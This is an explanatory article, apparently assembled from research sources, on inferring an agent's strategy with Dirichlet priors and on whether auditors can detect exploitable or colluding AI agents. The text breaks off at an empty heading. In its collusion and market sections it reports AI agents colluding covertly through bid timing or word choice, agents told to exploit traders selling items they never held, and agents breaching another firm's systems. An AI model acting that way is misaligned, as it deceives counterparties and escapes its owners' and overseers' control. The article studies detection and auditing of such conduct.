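# Inferring another agent's strategy with a Dirichlet prior, and whether this can reveal exploitable or colluding AI agents

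## What does it mean to infer an agent's strategy, and what would we want to learn about an AI agent?

Opponent modelling means using another agent's past actions to predict how it will act. The name comes from competitive games such as chess, where much of the early work was done, but the methods also apply to teammates, customers and other drivers. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action or current goal.

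Bayesian inference of another agent's strategy starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies the agent might use, and updates it after each observed action to give a posterior. If the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, each update amounts to adding one to the count for the observed action. Poker researchers have used this kind of inference to win more from weak players than a cautious strategy would.

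Companies now deploy AI agents that deal with other companies' agents, and the same inference might also be useful there. Someone with a record of those dealings could try to learn whether one agent has a weakness that others can exploit, or whether several agents are colluding against the rest. Below, the modeller is the player or auditor who infers a strategy, and the target is the agent whose strategy they infer.

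### Games, strategies and best responses

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to introduce the theory. Two players choose an action at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and both get 0 in a draw. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain always equals the other's loss. In a repeated game, the same players play many rounds and remember what happened, so a choice in round 50 can depend on the previous 49 rounds.

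A mixed strategy gives a probability for each available action. Suppose the target plays rock with probability r, paper with probability p and scissors with probability s. The modeller's average payoff per round then depends on the reply:

| Modeller plays | Average payoff | If r = 0.5, p = 0.25, s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | s − p | 0 |
| Paper | r − s | 0.25 |
| Scissors | p − r | −0.25 |

The best response to a given strategy is the strategy that earns the most against it. Here, that means always playing paper, because sometimes playing rock or scissors would lower the average winnings.

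A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing alone. In the only Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action with probability one third. A player who does this averages 0 against any opponent, and 0 is the value of the game, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) states that in two-player zero-sum games, the highest payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold the first.

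Equilibrium play is safe, but it wins nothing extra from a bad opponent. The reason to model an opponent is to win that extra amount. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who has played rock in each of the first thousand rounds. The equilibrium player still averages 0 against this opponent, while a player who switches to paper wins 1 per round for as long as the opponent keeps playing rock.

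### What the basic method takes for granted

A modeller never observes a mixed strategy. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) explains that a player in a repeated game learns which actions the others took, but not the probabilities behind them. The player also doesn't learn what an opponent would have done at a decision that play never reached. The modeller therefore has to infer the strategy from a sample of actions, and two assumptions make that sample easy to interpret.

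One assumption is that the target is stationary, meaning it always uses the same action probabilities in the same situation. The observed share of each action then approaches its true probability over many rounds. The other assumption is that the target does not react to the modeller.

Counting a target's actions can miss patterns in their order and responses to the modeller. A target that plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation plays each a third of the time, as an equilibrium player would, yet anyone who notices the order can win every round. Another target might always play whatever would have beaten the modeller's last action. A modeller that has been playing rock sees only paper, so it switches to scissors and wins once. The target then answers with rock, and the modeller keeps losing until it has seen rock often enough to change its reply.

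Albrecht and Stone report that early methods assumed fixed behaviour to avoid the complexity of tracking change. That is a reasonable motive, but it is not evidence that a given AI agent's behaviour is fixed.

### What "exploitable" means

In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a strategy is defined as the payoff of a best response to it, minus the value of the game to the player who makes that response. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives this definition for a single player's strategy. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, so for a target that draws each action independently from the same probabilities, exploitability is the largest of the three payoffs in the table. It is 1 for a target that always plays rock, 0.25 for the target that leans towards rock, and 0 for the equilibrium player.

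Match results are a poor guide to how much a best response could win from an agent. Timbers and colleagues used a standard learning method to train an agent on Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, then had it play against a near-equilibrium strategy. The agent lost 0.72 a game. A best response would have won about 2.39 a game, averaged over the two seats, which is slightly more than a best response wins from a player who picks actions at random. The near-equilibrium strategy won less because it was not tailored to the agent's weaknesses.

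Exploitability also measures only the worst case. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win. This may matter more to an auditor, because a flaw that any trader can easily find is a different problem from one that takes months of search.

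Most of what AI agents do for their owners is not zero-sum. A sale can benefit both sides, and there may be many equilibria with different payoffs, so there is no single value to measure a loss against. "Exploitable" is therefore used more loosely here, to mean that others can repeatedly push the agent into deals that are bad for its owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "policy exploitation" for cases where an agent identifies a flaw in its counterparty and builds a strategy around it. With agents that run on language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), the flaw may lie in how they interpret an argument. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, lists persuasion, anchoring on a first number and adversarial framing as possible ways to exploit them.

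Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured a mild version of this. Claude models bargained over the real belongings of 69 Anthropic employees in four parallel markets. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting the large model, Opus 4.5, or the small one, Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. The people with the weaker agent did not notice, and average fairness ratings for the two models' deals differed by only 0.01 points on a seven-point scale.

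This is evidence of a gap in bargaining skill. "Systematically exploitable" is a stronger claim, and the evidence does not establish that any counterparty had found a particular flaw in Haiku and could exploit it whenever it wanted. But it does suggest that owners' complaints will not reveal the problem, and it provides a usable benchmark, which is what a comparable agent gets for the same goods.

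Agents can earn a good deal more by deliberately exploiting others. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 language-model agents and told some of them to exploit other traders. Average weekly earnings per tested agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly through sales of items the sellers had never held.

### What "collusion" means

Collusion is coordinated play that benefits some agents at the expense of other agents or the operator, against the intent of the rules or the operator. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adopts the usual definition in economics, which is similar in that several actors deviate together from prescribed rules or norms to gain an advantage at others' expense.

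In explicit collusion, agents communicate, as when two selling agents exchange messages and agree on a minimum price. Agents can also collude tacitly, without communicating. For example, each seller may see from the other's prices that the other matches every cut and often follows a rise. Both then stop undercutting, and customers pay more than they would under competition.

The line between the two kinds is not always clear. Reid and colleagues describe agents that signal covertly through word choice, or through the size and timing of their bids, so that the action is also the message. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the distinction may not hold at all for agents whose communication is very different from human speech. Intent is another difficulty, since it is hard to ascribe any to a simple trading algorithm. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*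 (2026) requires colluders to communicate, at least implicitly, but beyond that requires only that some outsider end up worse off.

Tacit collusion between human firms is often lawful, so a modeller who finds tacit coordination has not necessarily found an offence. *Position* (2026), which favours certifying AI agents before they make market decisions, argues that this tolerance rests on an assumption that tacit collusion is difficult and unstable for people. It contends that the assumption fails for AI agents and that regulators should hold them to a stricter standard.

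Idowu and colleagues note that collusion is easier when a small group interacts repeatedly and its members can observe one another's behaviour. A modeller needs much the same conditions to learn anything, so the markets that suit the method best are also the ones where collusion is most plausible. But many modelling methods build a separate model of each agent and assume that the agents choose independently, given what they have all seen so far, which is false when they collude.

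### Shared deployments, and who could do the modelling

Strategy inference is of interest in shared deployments, where agents from several owners trade, bid or work side by side under common rules. Reid and colleagues give examples that already exist in part. Retailers run systems that change prices many times a day in response to competitors on Amazon. An automated bidder sells power from South Australia's Hornsdale battery. The firm Pactum supplies agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, though the supplier's side is still human. Dense markets of language-model agents mostly do not exist yet. In industry consultations, Reid and colleagues found that, as of mid-2026, organisations rarely connected agents to one another by design.

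Three parties might want to model an agent in such a place, and each works from a different record.

| Modeller | What it can observe | What it usually lacks | Can it set up new situations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival agent | Its own dealings with the target, and public prices or listings | The target's dealings with everyone else | Yes, through its own moves |
| Platform | Every offer, price and message on its own system | Owners' instructions, the agents' internals, contact elsewhere | Mainly in a separate test market |
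| Outside auditor | Whatever owners or the platform hand over, or answers to its own queries | Often the live trading record | Yes, in tests |

A rival has the narrowest view and the simplest motive, which is to earn more. The platform has by far the fullest record. In BazaarBench, the event log holds every call an agent makes, with its time, inputs and result, including attempts the platform blocked. This matters because, as Wang and colleagues observe, two negotiations can each look reasonable in isolation while the seller promises the same item to both buyers. Neither buyer could discover this alone. However, ten of the market's 31 action types carry free text, and a count of actions doesn't capture the content of those messages.

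An auditor's access depends on what others allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes three levels: black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), gray-box access (which adds partial information such as sampling probabilities), and white-box access (which includes the model's weights). Outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) likewise describe outside researchers as having black-box access and internal teams as having full access, and they conclude that no single actor has complete visibility. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that after OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days in OpenAI's offices.

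An agent's strategy depends on its model, its owner's instructions, its tools and its memory, so an auditor who can query the bare model may still know little about how the deployed agent plays. Someone with gray-box access to the deployed agent could, in simple cases, read its action probabilities directly and would have less need to infer them from counts of actions in its trading record.

To check for collusion, the auditor needs records from several owners at once, but Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation keeps its own logs and that these are not linked by default. Owners also have little reason to volunteer their records, because successful collusion earns them money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping audit trails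 coherent across organisations. In a marketplace, that operator would most naturally be the platform.

Suppose a modeller has a decent record of play and a posterior over how each agent plays. Can the modeller use that posterior to tell whether one agent is systematically exploitable, and not merely unlucky or less skilled? Can the modeller also tell whether several agents are colluding, when each agent's action frequencies may look ordinary on their own?

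## How does a Dirichlet prior turn observed actions into a belief and a reply?

A belief about the target's mixed strategy is a probability distribution over all the strategies the target might use. In rock-paper-scissors, a mixed strategy is a triple (r, p, s) of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. These triples form a triangle, with "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" at the corners and equilibrium play in the centre. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over this triangle, specified by one positive number per action.

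### The distribution and its update

Write a, b and c for the numbers attached to rock, paper and scissors, and A for their sum. The density of the Dirichlet distribution is

f(r, p, s) = [Γ(A) / (Γ(a) Γ(b) Γ(c))] · r^(a−1) · p^(b−1) · s^(c−1)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, with Γ(n) = (n−1)! for positive whole numbers. The part in square brackets is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Each additional action in the game adds one more factor of the same kind.

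Lin (2016), in *On The Dirichlet Distribution*, plots samples for several settings. With (1, 1, 1) the points cover the triangle evenly, so every mixed strategy is equally plausible. With (20, 20, 20) they cluster around the centre, and with (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) they crowd the edges, which suits a target that probably neglects at least one action. Lin also proves the two formulas that matter most in practice, given here for rock:

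- Mean of r = a / A
- Variance of r = a(A − a) / (A²(A + 1))

If m is the mean, the variance equals m(1 − m) / (A + 1). The proportions between a, b and c therefore determine the modeller's best guess, and a larger total, A, makes the modeller more confident in it.

To derive the update, take a stationary target that draws each action independently. A particular run of play with R rocks, P papers and S scissors then has probability r^R · p^P · s^S. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by this probability, and the exponents add:

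r^(a−1) · p^(b−1) · s^(c−1) × r^R · p^P · s^S = r^(a+R−1) · p^(b+P−1) · s^(c+S−1)

Apart from the constant, the right-hand side is the density of a Dirichlet with numbers (a + R, b + P, c + S). The posterior is therefore also a Dirichlet, and the modeller gets it from the prior by adding one to an action's number each time the target plays that action.

That is why people call a, b and c pseudo-counts. Lin illustrates them with an urn that starts with a red balls, b green balls and c blue balls. Each ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour. The chance that the next ball is red is the number of red balls divided by the total, and this equals the modeller's forecast probability that the next action will be rock. Under (1, 1, 1), the forecast for rock starts at 1/3 and rises to 2/4 after one rock is played.

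A pseudo-count of 1 thus works like one earlier sighting when the modeller makes a forecast. Ganzfried and Sun use the same arithmetic but interpret a pseudo-count of *a* as *a* − 1 sightings, because *a* − 1 is the exponent in the density. Under their interpretation, (1, 1, 1) represents no sightings.

The update uses only the totals R, P and S, so the order of play makes no difference. Lin sets out a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which shows that if a modeller would assign the same probability to an endless sequence of actions in any order, the modeller's beliefs are equivalent to thinking that the target draws every action from fixed but unknown probabilities. Ignoring order is therefore equivalent to assuming that the target is stationary and doesn't react.

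### Sixty rounds of rock-paper-scissors

A modeller starts from (1, 1, 1) and watches 60 rounds, in which the target plays rock 30 times, paper 18 times and scissors 12 times. The posterior is (31, 19, 13), with a total of 63.

| Action | Prior | Times seen | Posterior | Mean probability | Standard deviation | Modeller's expected payoff from playing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 30 | 31 | 0.49 | 0.06 | −0.10 |
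| Paper | 1 | 18 | 19 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Scissors | 1 | 12 | 13 | 0.21 | 0.05 | −0.19 |

The expected payoff from paper, r − s, is (31 − 13)/63 = 18/63, or about 0.29 a round. The raw frequencies would give 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, and the prior accounts for the small difference. Each probability had a standard deviation of 0.24 before any play, and 60 rounds have narrowed the belief considerably, but r − s still has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.10. The estimate is precise enough to make paper the obvious reply, but it may not be precise enough to justify an alarm about the target.

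### Choosing the prior

After t rounds, the modeller's forecast is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency. In *Belief Learning*, a survey article on learning in games, the weight on the observed frequency is t/(t + k). For a Dirichlet prior, k is the total of the pseudo-counts. The data and the prior have equal weight after k rounds, and the data have nine-tenths of the weight after 9k rounds, which is 27 rounds for a (1, 1, 1) prior and 540 for a (20, 20, 20) prior.

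A uniform prior is the usual choice when the modeller knows nothing about the target. It is weak when there are few actions, but its total pseudo-count grows with the number of actions. In the BazaarBench market, which has 31 action types, a pseudo-count of 1 for each type would weigh as much as 31 observations, and most of that weight would go to actions a given agent rarely takes.

The prior can also be centred on equilibrium play. In rock-paper-scissors this gives the same mean as the uniform prior, but in poker the two means differ widely, since a player who picks actions at random folds good hands as often as bad ones. Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, contrast their equilibrium-centred prior with earlier poker work by Southey and colleagues, who set every pseudo-count to 2. They multiply the equilibrium probabilities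 by a scaling factor, which determines how much evidence is needed to move the model away from equilibrium. They also raise very small probabilities to a minimum, because an action with zero probability under the model could never be observed. Their test game, a three-player version of the miniature poker game Kuhn poker, has infinitely many equilibria, so this prior still requires choosing which equilibrium to use.

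If the modeller has records of similar agents, it can fit the prior to them. Their average play gives the prior's mean, and the spread between agents determines the total of its pseudo-counts. If earlier agents played rock 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between agents, the variance formula gives A + 1 = 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.04² = 100, so the pseudo-counts should total about 100. Adding up all the earlier agents' actions would be a mistake, because it would treat those agents and the target as the same agent and could give a total in the tens of thousands.

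The same 60 rounds lead to quite different conclusions under these priors. The last row supposes that the earlier agents favoured paper.

| Prior | Pseudo-counts | Posterior mean (rock, paper, scissors) | Best reply | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (1, 1, 1) | 0.49, 0.30, 0.21 | Paper | 0.29 |
| All twos | (2, 2, 2) | 0.48, 0.30, 0.21 | Paper | 0.27 |
| Strong, centred on equilibrium | (20, 20, 20) | 0.42, 0.32, 0.27 | Paper | 0.15 |
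| Fitted to agents that favoured paper | (20, 50, 30) | 0.31, 0.43, 0.26 | Scissors | 0.11 |

If the target's true probabilities match its observed play, a modeller with the last prior expects to win 0.11 a round with scissors but loses an average of 0.20. If the target kept playing in the same proportions, this modeller would take 80 rounds to switch to paper. Past data help only if the target resembles the agents that produced them. Otherwise, a prior fitted to those data can do worse than using no past data.

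An auditor's finding therefore depends partly on the prior. An auditor who uses a strong equilibrium-centred prior is assuming that the agent is competent, and should say so. Using many priors at once can reduce this dependence. Quaeghebeur and de Cooman, in *Learning in games using the imprecise Dirichlet model*, build a learning rule that lets a player start with almost no assumptions about the opponent. In the simplest version, the modeller fixes the total of the pseudo-counts and considers every way of dividing it among the actions. With a total of 3, the expected payoff from paper after the 60 rounds lies between 15/63 and 21/63, or 0.24 and 0.33, and paper is the best reply under every division.

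### Replying to one averaged strategy

Ganzfried and Sun prove that the modeller can choose a reply using only the mean of the posterior, even though the posterior covers infinitely many strategies. Any reply has the same expected payoff against that mean strategy as against the whole posterior.

The proof takes a few lines. Let x be a mixed strategy of the target, with probability xⱼ on action j, and let f be the modeller's density over such strategies. Let u(σ, j) be the modeller's payoff from reply σ when the target plays j. Against a known x, the expected payoff is Σⱼ xⱼ u(σ, j). Against the whole belief, the modeller averages this over f:

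∫ f(x) [Σⱼ xⱼ u(σ, j)] dx = Σⱼ u(σ, j) [∫ xⱼ f(x) dx] = Σⱼ u(σ, j) x̄ⱼ

The first step swaps a finite sum with an integral and moves u(σ, j) outside the integral, since it does not depend on x. The remaining integral is x̄ⱼ, the mean probability of action j, so the last expression is the payoff against the mean strategy. The argument also holds if f is not a Dirichlet density or the game is not zero-sum.

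The Bayesian best response is therefore an ordinary best response to the mean strategy, (31/63, 19/63, 13/63). Southey and colleagues also tried replying to the single most probable strategy and to a strategy drawn at random from the posterior. By the theorem, neither reply can have a higher expected payoff than the reply to the mean if the prior is right. Small errors in the estimated probabilities also have little effect on the expected payoff. Ganzfried and Sun show that if every estimated probability is within δ of the truth, the expected payoff of a given reply is off by at most M × N × δ, where M is the largest payoff in absolute value and N is the number of actions. In rock-paper-scissors, an error of 0.05 in each probability changes the expected payoff by at most 0.15.

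A modeller that only wants to win needs just the mean of its posterior, because expected payoff is linear in the target's probabilities. Exploitability is the largest of several payoffs, so it is not linear, and an auditor who wants to measure it needs the whole posterior. The mean strategy can be much less exploitable than the strategies it averages. Under the uniform prior, for example, the mean strategy is the equilibrium, which has an exploitability of 0, but strategies drawn from that prior have an average exploitability of 4/9 because nearly all of them favour some actions over others.

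### Fictitious play

The resulting rule, to count actions and best-respond to their proportions, is much older than Bayesian poker programs. George Brown published it in 1951 as fictitious play. According to Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, it began as a method for computing equilibria, or perhaps as a description of how players reason before a game, and only later became a model of how people learn from real rounds. Berger (2005) notes in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that the modern rule differs slightly from Brown's in the order in which players update their beliefs.

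Fudenberg and Kreps note that these forecasts are consistent with a Dirichlet prior over a fixed, unknown mixed strategy. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, add that the Dirichlet form is a convenience, and that the rule's long-run behaviour depends instead on the player treating the opponent as stationary.

With this rule, the modeller also plans only one round ahead. That is reasonable if the target ignores what the modeller does and the modeller sees the target's action whatever it plays itself, as in rock-paper-scissors. A worse reply now would then neither influence the target nor help the modeller learn more about it.

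The model assumes that the other player draws actions from fixed probabilities, but a player who best-responds to changing counts does not. If both players use the rule, each is therefore wrong about the other. In two-player zero-sum games, their action frequencies still converge to an equilibrium, as Julia Robinson proved in 1951. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a game outside this class in which the frequencies never converge.

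Even when each player's action frequencies converge to an equilibrium, they can be misleading. Fudenberg and Levine describe a game in which two players earn 1 each if they choose different actions and nothing if they choose the same one. Both begin with slightly more weight on the other choosing B, so both choose A. After seeing A, each puts more weight on the other choosing A, so both choose B, and they keep alternating together forever. Each player's action frequencies approach half A and half B, which is the mixed equilibrium, yet the players match in every round and never earn anything. Counting each player's actions separately would not reveal this pattern, but counting the pairs of actions would.

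### One Dirichlet per situation

Most agents' action probabilities depend on the situation. A seller may accept a low offer at the end of the day that it would refuse in the morning. A modeller can handle this by keeping a separate Dirichlet, with its own pseudo-counts, for each situation it can distinguish. Ganzfried and Sun explain that this works at every decision point of a game in which all moves are visible, and also in games with private information if the players reveal it after each round.

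By keeping three sets of counts, one for each action the target might have played last, the modeller can detect the target that plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation, which they could not do with a single set. After 60 rounds, the counts for "after rock" have gone from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 21, 1). The modeller then predicts paper after a rock with probability 21/23, and playing scissors earns an expected 20/23, or 0.87.

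But this spreads the data over more counters. To bring the standard deviation of a probability near one half down to 0.05, A + 1 must be 100 by the variance formula, which means 96 observations for each situation on top of a (1, 1, 1) prior. If all situations come up equally often, the total observations needed are as follows.

| What the target's choice may depend on | Situations | Rounds needed |
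|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 96 |
| Its own last action | 3 | 288 |
| Both players' last actions | 9 | 864 |
| Both players' last two actions | 81 | 7,776 |
| Both players' last three actions | 729 | 69,984 |

These figures are optimistic because situations rarely come up equally often. A situation that arises in 1% of rounds needs 9,600 rounds by itself, and the posterior for one that never arises is just the prior. Ganzfried and colleagues face this problem even in their tiny poker game. A player's strategy there depends on its seat, so a modeller facing two opponents keeps six models, one for each opponent in each of three seats, and each hand updates only two of them. Their modeller plays an equilibrium strategy while it collects data and later switches to exploiting the opponents.

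A modeller who merges situations needs less data, but may merge two in which the target behaves differently. Fudenberg and Levine observe that when data are scarce, a simple rule may be better even in a complex environment, because a complex rule will overfit. With 60 rounds and nine situations, each counter gets fewer than seven observations on average, so a (1, 1, 1) prior still supplies almost a third of the forecast.

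Separate Dirichlets also assume that what the target does in one situation is no evidence of what it will do in another. Ganzfried warns that averaging the probabilities separately in each situation does not, in general, preserve expected payoffs. For example, suppose a deal needs an agent's approval twice, and the modeller thinks it equally likely that the agent always approves or never does. The average probability of approval at each step is one half, and multiplying the two gives a 25% chance that the deal is completed, although the modeller's belief implies 50%. Independent Dirichlets avoid this error because the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages, but they rule out beliefs like this one, in which the agent's two choices are linked.

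With several opponents, Ganzfried notes, the average must also keep their joint distribution, which separate models of each agent cannot do. Updating any of these counts also requires the modeller to know which situation the target was in, and so which count to increase. In poker, the modeller may not know this, because a player who folds usually does not show its cards.

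## What if part of the other agent's situation is hidden?

In poker and most negotiations, the target acts on information the modeller cannot see. Ganzfried and Sun illustrate the difficulty with a small poker game. Each player puts $1 in the pot. The target gets a king or a jack with equal probability, and the modeller always holds a queen. The target then bets $10 or $1. The modeller can call, matching the bet and comparing cards, or fold and give up the pot.

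A model of this target needs four counters, one for each combination of card and bet size. If the modeller calls, it sees the card and knows which counter to increase. If it folds, it sees only the bet size, so it doesn't know which card's counter to increase.

Leaving out the folded hands would bias the model. At this game's equilibrium, the target bluffs (bets big) with five-sixths of its jacks, while the modeller calls every small bet and a quarter of the big ones. Among the jacks the modeller sees, the share of big bets is (5/6 × 1/4) / (5/6 × 1/4 + 1/6) = 5/9. Counting only those hands would give a bluffing rate of 56%, but the true rate is 83%.

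### Summing over the hidden cards

A Bayesian modeller can learn from a folded hand by considering every card the target might have held. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper first presented in 2005, set out the calculation for two-player poker. Write x(b | z, d) for the probability that a strategy x takes action b when the public situation is z and the target's hidden card is d. For a hand in which the target made k decisions:

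- Card revealed: P(hand | x) ∝ x(b₁ | z₁, d) × … × x(bₖ | zₖ, d)
- Card hidden: P(hand | x) ∝ Σ_d [x(b₁ | z₁, d) × … × x(bₖ | zₖ, d)]

The sum covers every card the target could hold, given the cards the modeller can see, and ∝ means "proportional to". The formulas omit the probabilities of the deal and of the modeller's own actions because these are the same for every candidate strategy and cancel. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the factor these formulas give for each hand, then rescaled to total 1.

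Suppose the modeller's pseudo-counts are 10 for a big bet and 3 for a small bet when the target holds a king, and 4 and 9 when it holds a jack. The modeller expects the target to bet big with 4/13 of its jacks, or 0.308. The target bets big and the modeller folds, so the card stays hidden. The probability that it was a jack is 4/13 divided by (10/13 + 4/13), or 2/7. If it was a jack, the estimate for jacks should rise to 5/14. If it was a king, that estimate should stay at 4/13. The new mean is 2/7 × 5/14 + 5/7 × 4/13 = 0.322, which matches Ganzfried and Sun's figure.

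The posterior becomes a mixture of two Dirichlet distributions instead of a single one. One has a higher count for the jack, and the other has a higher count for the king. Further hidden hands add more distributions to the mixture.

### Three replies from a sample of strategies

Southey and colleagues approximated the posterior by drawing 1,000 complete strategies from the prior before each match. After each hand, they multiplied each strategy's weight by the probability of that hand under that strategy. They compared three replies: one to the weighted average of the sample (Bayesian best response), one to the strategy with the most weight (maximum a posteriori, or MAP), and one to a strategy drawn at random in proportion to the weights (Thompson sampling).

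They warn that a MAP player may never fully explore the target's strategy. Thompson sampling explores more because it sometimes acts as if the target had a less probable strategy.

One test used Leduc hold'em, which has six cards and two rounds of betting, with a separate Dirichlet prior for each situation. Over 200 hands, all three replies won more from opponents drawn from the prior than did an equilibrium strategy or an existing program that counted frequencies without a prior. The differences between the three were small. Southey and colleagues caution that an opponent drawn from the modeller's own prior is the best case for a Bayesian method. In matches against an equilibrium player, one sampled strategy became much more probable than the rest within 20 hands, so the three replies became almost identical.

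Full Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁸ states, and a player will almost never meet the same situation twice, so keeping a separate counter for each situation is useless. The prior for this game instead comes from an expert's model in which ten numbers, such as how often a player bluffs compared with equilibrium play, determine a whole strategy. Each hand then gives information about every other situation, provided the expert's description fits the target. Thompson sampling with this prior did about as well as the counting program over 200 hands, with a small advantage near the end.

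### An exact calculation, and what it cannot learn

Ganzfried and Sun found an exact method for games like theirs, in which the target makes one visible choice per hand and never reveals its card. Suppose the target has made 101 big bets and 100 small ones. It could have held a king for anywhere from 0 to 101 of the big bets and 0 to 100 of the small ones, which gives 102 × 101 = 10,302 combinations. The method computes the posterior for each combination and takes their average, weighted by the probability of each combination. Their program did this in 19 milliseconds.

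The number of combinations rises steeply with the number of hidden states. With ten possible hidden states instead of two, there are over four trillion ways to divide 100 observations of a single action among them. The program also failed numerically in 29% of trials with up to 200 bets of each size, though better software might fix that.

A more basic limit is that the exact method may not improve as it sees more hands. In tests with every pseudo-count set to 2, it did no better after 100 hands than at the start. It averaged about $0 a hand, compared with −$0.375 for equilibrium play and $0.50 for a best response to the target's true strategy. This is because the overall rate of big bets depends only on the sum of the target's probabilities of betting big with a king and with a jack. If the prior treats the two cards alike, the modeller still considers a big bet equally likely to come from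 either card after 1,000 hidden hands. It therefore always calls, breaks even on average and never learns whether this target bluffs. Ganzfried and Sun conclude that a modeller needs to see some of the private information to learn anything useful beyond its prior.

Sampling did worse. With only ten sampled strategies, the average result of the Bayesian best response fell from −$0.07 at the start to −$0.31 after 100 hands.

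### Why a sampled posterior can settle on the wrong strategy

Ganzfried later showed why more data can fail to help. He calls a method consistent if its model of a target with a fixed strategy always converges to that strategy, whichever strategies the method sampled. He proves that sampled Bayesian best response is not consistent even in rock-paper-scissors, where nothing is hidden.

In one example, the target plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the samples are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The model is a weighted average of the samples, so its probability for rock cannot exceed 0.5.

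Ganzfried's other example shows that it is not enough for some average of the samples to equal the true strategy. The target plays each action a third of the time, which is the average of the three samples below. In the long run, each sample's weight depends on the product of its three probabilities. The last column gives the weights after 300 rounds with 100 of each action, starting from equal weights.

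| Sampled strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Product | Weight after 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.032 | 99.8% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.2% |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.018 | Almost 0 |

The modeller would play scissors and expect to win 0.2 a round, but would win nothing. An auditor using the same method would be almost certain that an unexploitable target had an exploitability of 0.2.

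The error arises because Bayes' rule weights each sample by how well it alone explains the whole record, so the weight gathers on the best single sample even when a mixture would fit better. Nguyen, Seo and Wang observed the same problem in larger games in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026). Their targets chose at random from a set of known strategies before each play. They measured regret, which is how far a modeller falls short of a best response, scaled so that 1 is the regret from assuming that the target picks every action with equal probability. The regret of Bayesian best response over a library of the known strategies stayed between 0.07 and 0.15, while a method that estimated the mixing proportions got below 0.01.

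Drawing more samples reduces the error, but Ganzfried notes that the number needed may grow exponentially with the size of the game.

### Searching all strategies at once

Ganzfried's alternative looks for the most probable strategy among all possible ones. It describes a strategy by the probability y_r of each complete sequence r of the target's own actions, instead of the probability of each separate action. The probability of a folded hand is then a weighted sum of these numbers, and the logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

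Σ_r (α_r − 1) log y_r + Σ_t log(Σ_{r ∈ O_t} q_r y_r)

The first part comes from the prior, which has one parameter α_r per sequence. In the second part, O_t contains the sequences consistent with what the modeller saw in hand t, and q_r weights each by the probability of the cards that go with it. The logarithm of a weighted sum is concave, so the whole expression is concave if every α_r is at least 1. Any local maximum is then a global maximum, and a computer can find it by taking small uphill steps, adjusting the numbers after each step so that they still form a valid strategy.

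This finds the peak of the posterior rather than its mean. Replying to the mean would give the highest expected payoff, but Ganzfried uses the peak because computing the mean is intractable in these games.

He tested the method on two-player Kuhn poker, in which each player antes $1, gets one of three cards and can bet $1. The modeller played 3,000 hands against each of 100 opponents drawn from the prior. Each sampling method used ten strategies.

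| Modeller's method | Expected winnings per hand at the end |
|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | $0.576 |
| Ganzfried's method | $0.573 |
| Sampled Bayesian best response | $0.557 |
| Sampled Thompson | $0.547 |
| Sampled MAP | $0.537 |
| Best equilibrium strategy for that opponent | $0.173 |

The new method overtook the others within 100 hands and almost reached the maximum. But it earned only 1.6 cents more than sampled Bayesian best response, which earned 38 cents more than equilibrium play. In this game, modelling the opponent at all mattered far more than consistency. The conditions were also favourable, since every opponent played a fixed strategy drawn from the prior that the methods assumed.

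### What the modeller must do to learn

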